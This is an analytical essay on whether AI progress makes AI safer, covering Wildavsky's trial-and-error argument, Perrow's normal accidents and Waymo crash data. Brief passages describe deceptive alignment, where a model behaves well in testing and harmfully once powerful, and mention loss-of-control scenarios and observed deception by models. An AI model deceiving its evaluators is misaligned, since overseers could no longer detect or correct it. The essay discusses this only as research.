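# Whether progress in AI makes AI safer, and whether safeguards must cost innovation

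## What the claim says and what would count as safer

Many people who build, sell or write about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that progress in the technology makes it safer. Daniel Castro gave a careful version of this claim in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published on 16 September 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He wrote that a more capable AI could do more harm, but could also be better at recognising dangerous actions, keeping to its constraints and detecting attacks. It could also give researchers better tools for finding weaknesses in software, studying what goes on inside a model, testing safeguards, and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails). Holding AI back might therefore limit both some dangers and the means of dealing with them.

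Castro's argument is almost entirely about what could happen, and he does not claim that greater capability necessarily makes AI safer. "Capability and safety can therefore move in different directions," he wrote, and he wants governments and companies to invest in testing, monitoring and security while capabilities grow. He disputes the inference that a smarter system must be harder to control, and for that he only needs to show that it might not be. Showing that progress *does* make AI safer requires first defining "safer" and then providing evidence.

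Castro wrote during a dispute over whether to slow AI development. Earlier that month, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic had resigned, warning that AI could soon kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The claim matters in late 2026 because if progress itself makes AI safer, slowing it would sacrifice some safety. The claim's best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*, he has also argued that fear discourages people from funding work that could make AI safer. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that he has an interest in the matter, since he can sell more chips if AI faces fewer restrictions. Axios'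 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration resists a slowdown for a different reason, which is that China would not join it.

### Three readings and a separate claim about cost

Some advocates mean that a more capable system is itself safer. Huang made this claim to the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025. As reported in Ticong (2025), *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*, he said that AI systems had become 100 times more capable and that the added power was going into accuracy. He said a model now breaks a problem into parts, checks whether it is certain, and does more research if it is not. This describes how developers have used the added power, but they could instead use it to make the system faster or to let it act for longer without supervision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more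 generally that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, doubts that a technology like AI is safe or unsafe in itself. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he compared it to a laptop, whose safety depends on what somebody does with it. He contrasted the laptop with an aeroplane, which can be unsafe even with a good pilot because of how its makers built it. A model that only answers questions is somewhat like the laptop. One that works for hours with access to other people's computers is more like the aeroplane, since it may go wrong when no user is controlling it.

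Other advocates mean that progress supplies tools for making *other* systems safer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the need for defences against dangerous AI is the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly. His immediate example is security, where he says engineers have a narrow window in which to use the best available models to protect critical computer systems. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti similarly argues against a ban on uncontrolled research because it would deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself. The tools can also be used on AI itself. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* reports that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in a model's work.

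A broader idea is that a society that keeps innovating copes better with harm. Partly for this reason, OpenAI releases gradually stronger systems, which lets its staff learn from real use and gives everyone else time to adapt. It says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", but on the condition that progress comes in steps small enough for the lessons of one system to carry over to the next. *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, a Bloomberg column from May 2024 that ran in the Irish Times, offers the printing press as a precedent. Hardly anyone worked out its dangers beforehand, and people dealt with problems as they came up. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a general case for safety through trial and error long before.

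A related claim is that safeguards need not come at the expense of innovation. Castro makes this claim in his title and has since applied it to antitrust law. The *Publications* page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) summarises his October 2026 argument that policymakers should not make companies choose between competing hard and cooperating on serious safety risks. Ng likewise expects a focus on responsible uses of AI to bring its benefits sooner and make people safer. Amodei took the opposite view in a June 2026 essay, writing that every new technology presents a dilemma between innovation and safety, because rules that make harm less likely can also reduce the benefits and discourage new work.

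Either claim can be true without the other. Pachocki holds only one of them, since he wants smarter models for defence but warns in the same essay that progress in getting AI to behave well may not sufficiently outpace progress in its intelligence. A model with superhuman skill at breaking into computers can help a hospital's engineers find the holes in their network and still be more dangerous to run than the model it replaced. Conversely, a bank's chatbot might make fewer mistakes every year without yielding any tool that people outside the bank could use.

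A country's ability to cope with harm from AI can change independently of how safe its AI systems are and what tools its researchers have. With fast emergency services and sound insurance, it may recover well from AI failures even if neither the systems nor the tools improve. Or both may improve while hospital and power station staff forget how to work by hand, so that a rare failure does more damage than a common one used to.

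How much safeguards slow innovation is a separate question from whether progress makes AI safer. Even if greater capability did nothing for safety, a developer might have a cheap test that catches most dangerous faults overnight, and using it would barely slow innovation. If instead every new model were safer than the last, supplied better defences and left society more adaptable, a law requiring a year of testing before each release would still slow innovation, and it would delay those safety gains too.

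### Six terms

People in this debate use terms loosely and often offer evidence for one property as evidence for another. The definitions here follow, with small changes, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Each comes with an example from a taxi ride.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, whether for good or harm. In the taxi, it is the driver's skill, which would serve equally well for a getaway. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as the taxi's seat belts or the speed limit. AI safeguards include testing, monitoring, training a model to refuse harmful requests, restricting who may use it, and legal duties.

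*Reliability* means how rarely a system fails in ordinary use. A reliable taxi starts every morning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relies on a standard definition, the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". A good record under those conditions may be weak evidence of how the system will perform under others. *Robustness* means how well a system keeps working correctly under unusual or hostile inputs. A robust taxi holds the road on ice and when another driver tries to push it off. Bengio and colleagues expressly include attempts by malicious users to make an AI system act harmfully.

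*Resilience* is the ability of a system or society to absorb a failure, recover from it and learn from it. After a taxi crash, for example, an ambulance comes quickly, the insurer pays, and engineers redesign the junction, none of which requires improving the taxi itself.

*Alignment* is how far an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A skilled taxi driver who takes a longer route to raise the fare is still badly aligned with the passenger. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is trying to accomplish the task as given, such as getting the passenger to the airport. Value alignment is holding to broader principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, such as staying off the pavement even when the passenger is late and hasn't said to avoid it.

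Huang's account of models that check their own answers is mostly about reliability. Even if it is entirely right, it doesn't establish how those models respond to a determined attacker, or what they do when the quickest way to reach a goal is to use someone else's computer without permission.

### Safer per use and safer in total

Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Their definition of risk has a second ingredient, severity, and NIST similarly cautions that some types of failure do greater harm than others. To get from the risk of a single use to the harm a system does in the world, one more quantity is necessary, the number of uses:

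expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × average damage per failure

"Failure" here has to cover any use that ends in harm. When a swindler uses a chatbot to write a flawless fraudulent letter, the chatbot has worked reliably, so a count of malfunctions would leave out the harm to the victim.

In an invented example, an AI assistant makes payments for small businesses. The old version handles a million payments a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, with an average loss of $50 per error. The new version gets only one in ten thousand wrong, so more firms adopt it, and it handles 20 million payments a month. Later the firms let it make larger payments, and the average loss rises to $200.

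| Assistant | Uses a month | Chance of failure per use | Failures a month | Average damage | Expected harm a month | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| New, same size of payment | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $50 | $100,000 | half a cent |
| New, larger payments | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $200 | $400,000 | 2 cents |

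The new assistant is safer per use in both rows, even counting the larger losses. But it does more total harm than the old one, twice as much at first and eight times as much later. When the failure rate falls tenfold, total harm falls only if the number of uses multiplied by the average damage grows less than tenfold. Here that product grows 20-fold and then 80-fold.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A firm choosing between the two assistants should look at harm per use, while an insurer that covers all the customers has to pay for the total harm. The total can also mislead if it leaves out the harm done by whatever the system replaced. Suppose that clerks used to make the other 19 million payments and got one in 500 wrong, at the same $50 per error. Their mistakes cost $1.9 million a month. If the new assistant takes over their work and the payments stay the same size, the harm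 done by AI doubles, but the total harm from payment errors falls from $1.95 million to $100,000 a month. Bengio and colleagues use the related term *marginal risk* for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Each version of the claim addresses only part of the formula. If more capable systems are themselves safer, each use is less likely to fail. Better tools make failures in other systems less likely or less damaging. A society that copes well limits the damage from each failure and, as people learn from it, makes the next one less likely. None of these determines the number of uses, and people tend to give more work to a system that does it better.

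Firms can routinely estimate risk where they can count failures, as with payments, but nobody can count failures for the gravest scenarios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Castro objected that no historical record or empirical model supports any such figure. Castro is right that the figure is a personal estimate. But a missing record does not make the chance small, and even a small chance matters when the damage is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

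## The argument that safety comes from trial, error and recovery

The belief that a society copes better with harm if it keeps innovating is much older than today's AI. Aaron Wildavsky, of the University of California, Berkeley, gave it its fullest defence. In March 1979, just after he had argued in the magazine *American Scientist* that taking no risk is the highest risk of all, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. When the accident seemed to refute him, he replied in a letter to the magazine, *Trial Without Error* (1979), that people learn only from error, so a rule that permits no trial without a guarantee against error would stop the learning and leave old dangers in place.

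Wildavsky developed the argument in *Richer is Safer* (1980) and in a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), by contrasting two strategies. Anticipation means finding dangers and preventing the harm, while resilience means dealing with difficulties after they occur, including ones that nobody expected. A town beside a river anticipates floods when it builds a wall. It becomes more resilient when it acquires savings and spare housing, which would help just as much after a fire. Wildavsky wanted some of each strategy but disagreed with the balance between them. He conceded in his letter that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond.

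### Four premises

His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee most dangers.
2. Small failures reveal dangers that forethought has missed.
3. Wealth and technical skill increase a society's power to repair damage, whatever caused it.
4. Forbidding trials until someone proves them harmless prevents the learning and slows the growth of wealth.

Therefore a society that permits trials and repairs the damage will usually become safer than one that tries to prevent every error.

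His evidence about foresight was informal. He told Phillips, in the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, that he had asked many people and searched the literature for anything important that somebody had predicted in his lifetime, and had found nothing. He gave AIDS as an example of a danger for which nobody could have prepared a remedy, though a thriving biotechnology industry could start looking for one. AI does not fit this premise well. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing wrote about losing control to intelligent machines in 1951, and the idea goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1872. But before he would favour prevention, Wildavsky wanted to know in detail what would happen, how and when, and to have a remedy that would not do more harm than the danger itself.

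He thought trials were necessary partly because the same thing tends to have both good and bad effects. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but chlorine also prevents worse illnesses. If nobody can sort such things into safe and dangerous beforehand, people have to try them and adjust. He wrote in 1979 that the first models of a new machine are rarely reliable and that experience removes the bugs.

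Most of his evidence concerns wealth. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that almost every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. The 1981 version added data from the United Kingdom, where people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. In *Wealthier Is Healthier* (1980), he ranked countries, and groups of Americans, by income and found that those with higher incomes were healthier, except at the very top. Cyrus McCormick probably invented his mechanical reaper for profit, but it also improved nutrition. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the 1988 book, quotes the liability lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

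These figures show that wealth and health go together, but the premise needs wealth to improve health. Illness also lowers earnings, and a third factor, such as sanitation or honest government, may produce both wealth and health. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, accepted the link on average but not at the margin. He noted that relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada, and that infant mortality was higher in the United States than in most industrial countries. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, argued that governments deserve some of the credit for better health. He pointed to public health monitoring, a form of anticipation that might not have happened under the policies Wildavsky preferred. Wildavsky admitted in *Wealthier Is Healthier* that his claim about lost opportunities "cannot be proved",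 because nobody can rerun history with the forbidden trials allowed.

His case against forbidding trials is partly about arithmetic. Engineers used to estimate the load on a bridge and multiply it by ten or so to be sure. He complained to Phillips that regulators now add a margin at every step of a calculation that may have 200 steps. If each margin is only 10 percent and they all multiply, the result is too cautious by a factor of about 190 million, and people no longer know the real risk. Caution on that scale also costs so much that only large organisations can afford it. They tend to respond to trouble in the same way, so an unexpected event is more likely to be a catastrophe.

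### His exception for large-scale harm

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a world in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe. People there would need to anticipate any disaster they could not recover from. But they could imagine a limitless number of such disasters, and preparing for all of them could use up the resources needed for the few that happen. In 1979 Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came.

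He therefore gave two reasons to prevent a danger, which were that people understand it well or that they could not recover from it. These reasons conflict for loss of control over AI, because people understand the danger poorly but might be unable to recover from it. His remarks to Phillips on genetically engineered organisms suggest that he leaned towards going ahead in such cases. He said he would go ahead with the organisms because even the fiercest critics agreed that a disaster was very unlikely, while the benefits to patients and farmers were large and close. That reasoning depends on agreement that the danger is remote, and Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction shows that there is no such agreement about AI.

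### What learning from failure requires

People can learn from a failed trial only if somebody notices that it went wrong. The damage must also stay small enough for everyone else to carry on, which is why Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown in small doses. People must then be able to repair the damage, or at least survive it and try again. Finally, others who run the same risk must learn what the victims learned and change what they do.

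AI failures are often hard to see. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Public records of such failures are sparse. The AI Incident Database, a collection of cases, relies on news reports and so misses whatever journalists do not cover.

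A system might also hide its failures. Researchers use the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that behaves well in testing and harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but developers can't learn from a deception until they detect it.

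Even genuine success can leave people ignorant of what could go wrong. Commercial nuclear power had no major accident in its first fifteen years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of American nuclear regulation, this became a problem because the industry had too few past failures to easily anticipate the next one.

Damage is more likely to stay limited when trials are independent. Suppose a thousand hospitals use a thousand different diagnostic tools, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. About ten hospitals will be affected, and the others can learn from them. If all thousand use the same model, with the same 1 percent chance of a flaw, the expected number of affected hospitals is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none is affected and a 1 percent chance that all are. Most of the time, then, there is no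 failure to learn from, and if the model does have the flaw, there is no unaffected hospital to take the patients.

Short quotes Wildavsky as saying that backups and competing firms make a system safer only if one can fail without the others failing too. Wildavsky wanted a variety of energy sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about applications that all rely on one AI model, and compare the risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. One advantage of a shared model is that a developer who runs it centrally can correct every copy at once. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its trained parameters.

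Trial and error cannot correct an error that nobody survives. If each new generation of frontier models carried a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 50 generations without one would be only about 60 percent. But if people learned enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total chance of disaster would stay below 2 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether ordinary failures teach people how to avoid fatal ones. Narayanan and Kapoor believe they do. They argue that a system has to do well at minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be sent back for repair. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will take orders too literally, but it does not address deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system would pass the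 early tests.

Recovery from a lesser disaster could be painful too. Containing a runaway AI might mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends preparing society to withstand this. It adds that the public cannot tell whether any existing plans would still work if a whole country lost that infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that preparation improves with practice, but that there are few chances to practise. It treats the cyberthreats that followed Mythos, an Anthropic model, as preparation for the next generation of threats.

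Lessons spread badly when those who learn them gain by keeping quiet, or when others are free to ignore them. Wildavsky trusted competing firms to learn from their mistakes. Short replied that this assumes a company's short-term interests favour trial and error that improves safety, and that researchers have seldom found this to be true. He did not think governments were better. In 1981 an electrical fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, sent toxic soot through the building and into the streets. The state's fire code already required sealed ventilation shafts near such equipment, but the state had exempted itself. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make organisations reluctant to share what went wrong with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would require companies to report harmful events and would protect whistleblowers.

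### Perrow's objection to added safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in some systems, adding safeguards does not make failures very unlikely, even though it is an obvious response when failures can be hidden or irreversible. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators do not expect, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads from part to part before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises his view that in such systems a major accident becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to increase safety. Warnings and safeguards are themselves parts of the system, so they create new interactions and new kinds of accident.

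Chernobyl is the standard example of a safety measure creating new risks. The operators were testing whether the turbine's leftover momentum could supply emergency power after a blackout, and they disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems to run the test. Nichols and Wildavsky give this account in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), and they found milder cases in American plants. Insulation that protects workers from hot pipes also hides cracks. Security checks delayed experts who needed to enter Three Mile Island during the accident. Snubbers are devices that hold pipes still in an earthquake, and an inspector told Nichols and Wildavsky that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000". The devices must be regularly removed and refitted, and they put the pipes under more stress in everyday running.

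Wildavsky shared Perrow's observation and used it to criticize regulators who add requirements part by part without asking how they affect the whole plant. But the observation also weakens his own argument, because a small error in a tightly coupled system may grow, and then people can't learn from it without serious harm.

The main reply to Perrow is that his theory is too pessimistic. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* makes this argument while accepting the difficulty he described, and proposes managing safety as a property of the whole system. The history of nuclear power gives this some support. Engineers learned to estimate how likely different chains of failures are to end in an accident, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Book Review* reports Wellock's view that the method slowly made plants both safer and more efficient, but the reviewer is not sure how much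 of this to believe.

Safeguards for AI can backfire in a similar way. One proposal would let a chatbot see a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this gives the system more access to sensitive data, and that such safeguards can increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

### Resilience as a policy for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably the closest to Wildavsky among today's writers on AI. They call AI a normal technology, meaning it resembles electricity or the internet, and they expect its effects to take decades because institutions change slowly. Since nobody can reliably establish its risks before release, they want governments to prepare for harm in general. Their proposals include protecting the free press, funding research on risks, building early-warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. They also favour competition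 and open-weight releases, though more cautiously.

They reject *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They argue that the necessary knowledge has already spread and that training is getting cheaper. A country that relies on such controls also has few other defenses if somebody steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such bottleneck. By their estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so nonproliferation could give defenders only that much time, though they grant that defenders could use it. Against bioweapons, they would put safeguards on the steps an attacker takes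 after consulting a chatbot, such as ordering synthetic DNA or obtaining dangerous materials. Bengio and colleagues also list DNA screening among resilience measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

The later essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about safety. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its dangers emerge without warning, even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, because attackers can use AI without first reorganising a company. They also do not promise a smooth transition. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

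The biggest threat to Kapoor and Narayanan's policy may be neglect. Wildavsky expected societies to gain much of their resilience from growing wealth, without a plan. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience takes planning and money from many agencies and companies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI developers by decree. They consider the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

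They also admit that open-weight releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise policymakers to be ready to change course if the evidence changes. That advice is sensible for most of their proposals, but it does not work for open weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, wants more safety work done before release. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, he describes safety as one of the achievements of progress. Early cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. People investigated such disasters and fixed the causes, but only after someone had been hurt. During the twentieth century, societies therefore began to test drugs and inspect buildings in advance, a change Crawford welcomes.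 He asks people who favour technology to look eagerly for AI's risks and solve them, without using them as a reason to stop. He cites the cautious, gradual introduction of driverless cars in the United States as a model. He warns against repeating what happened with nuclear power, where he thinks demands for proof of safety halted progress for decades.

This answers Short's complaint about Wildavsky, that the people who suffer from a trial are often not the ones who chose to run it. Testing in advance spares some of these people. However, Crawford's solutionism does not help developers decide whether to wait or release a system anyway when it is ready before the solution to its risks.

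A third proposal would build resilience into the AI system itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguish *resistance* to known threats from resilience to unforeseen ones, and take the immune system as their model. In the design described in the paper's 2025 version, *R²AI*, a fast filter screens the system's inputs and outputs and passes difficult cases to a slower, more capable model that reasons about safety. In a simulated "wind tunnel", an attacker program keeps looking for weaknesses while a verifier checks the responses, and the system trains on the results. Failures in real use feed back into the simulation. The design has many interacting parts, a feature Perrow linked to accidents.

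Sun and colleagues want safety and capability to rise at the same rate, and they say that capability is currently well ahead. To show how the two could keep pace indefinitely, they offer a short proof. Let M be the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe, and Aₜ the system after t upgrades. They assume that:

- at some point developers have a safe system, so that Aₜ ∈ M for some t;
- there is a method of upgrading that always turns a safe system into another safe one, so that if Aₜ ∈ M, then Aₜ₊₁ ∈ M.

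It follows that every later system is safe too. The logic is sound, but the second assumption contains nearly everything one would want to prove, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis. The design allows for the possibility that this assumption fails. If the system crosses a red line, or meets a threat beyond its safeguards, developers halt it, redefine what counts as safe and start again from a version they can verify. This works only if they notice in time and the damage is still reversible. Sun and colleagues write that biological organisms can tolerate individual failures, but that a single catastrophic failure of advanced AI might be permanent.

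## Driverless cars as a measured safety gain

Car crashes allow a much firmer test of whether AI reduces harm than most AI failures do, because they are frequent, easy to notice and mostly survivable, and police have recorded them for decades. Almost all the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it has driven much further than its rivals and publishes its mileage. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

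### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

The basic calculation uses only the number of crashes and miles driven for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Operators must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the areas where it operates. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, it also weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive.

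Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and it compares crashed *vehicles* per mile because crashes per mile would mislead. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

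NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. The adjusted rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower rather than 82 percent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its advantage there may be slightly larger than it reports.

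### The results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars, sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest gain was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96 percent fewer such collisions that caused injuries (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer that deployed an airbag (76 to 98 percent). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle, and it did not do significantly worse than people in any crash type.

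The figures through June 2026 are similar. Waymo reports the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction, which together give the counts in the first three rows below.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
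| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury, one vehicle rear-ending another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. There could easily have been one or seven by chance. But if crashes follow the usual statistical model for rare events, even the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval is a reduction of about 85 percent.

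Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The second figure is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking abruptly. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, a mechanical failure unrelated to the driving software.

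### How well the result holds up

Waymo's researchers did most of this work. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, said in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The journalist Timothy Lee agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that "no one else has picked up the baton".

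In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Its researchers discarded duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports. In Austin, where the sample was small, their overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

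The IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the written crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions from all operators. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. The federal form records injuries and airbag deployments in separate entries, so an operator's wording affects them less.

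Another doubt is that driverless cars may injure fewer people because they are often empty, such as when a robotaxi is on its way to a passenger. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless cars in reported crashes were unoccupied. Among crashes serious enough to meet one of Jang's thresholds, 66 percent of those with human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28 percent of those with driverless cars. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44 percent, so empty seats explain about two fifths of the difference. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats therefore can't account for most of the gain.

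The choice of roads limits the evidence more seriously. Waymo drives on streets it has mapped in advance, mostly with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, in cities with hardly any snow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the IIHS study, account for 22 percent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways, but has too few miles there for a comparison. Its record therefore comes from the places where it chose to operate, and is weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a blizzard or on a rural highway.

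The size of the gain also depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly steady across its five cities, at 0.5 to 0.9 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent, in San Francisco. The IIHS, counting police-reportable crashes, found a reduction of only 35 percent there and 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what is reportable may explain the gap between the cities.

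An average human driver is arguably too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it did account for the age of the car in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models.

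A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with professional drivers and concluded that its rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The transport writer Andrew Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that this figure rests on three crashes. In one, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla hit another car in the queue at 98 miles per hour, and that car bumped the Waymo. Waymo's own method counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one belongs in the count. But dropping a single crash lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.0, so the data can't support a conclusion either way.

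Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in this respect. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. Waymo's rate is higher on those figures, but one fewer crash would have made it lower. The comparison also has the flaw described earlier, because it sets crashes per Waymo vehicle against deaths per mile driven by everyone. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that about 2 billion miles would be enough. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, reaching that total would take roughly eight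 more years, or less if the fleet grows.

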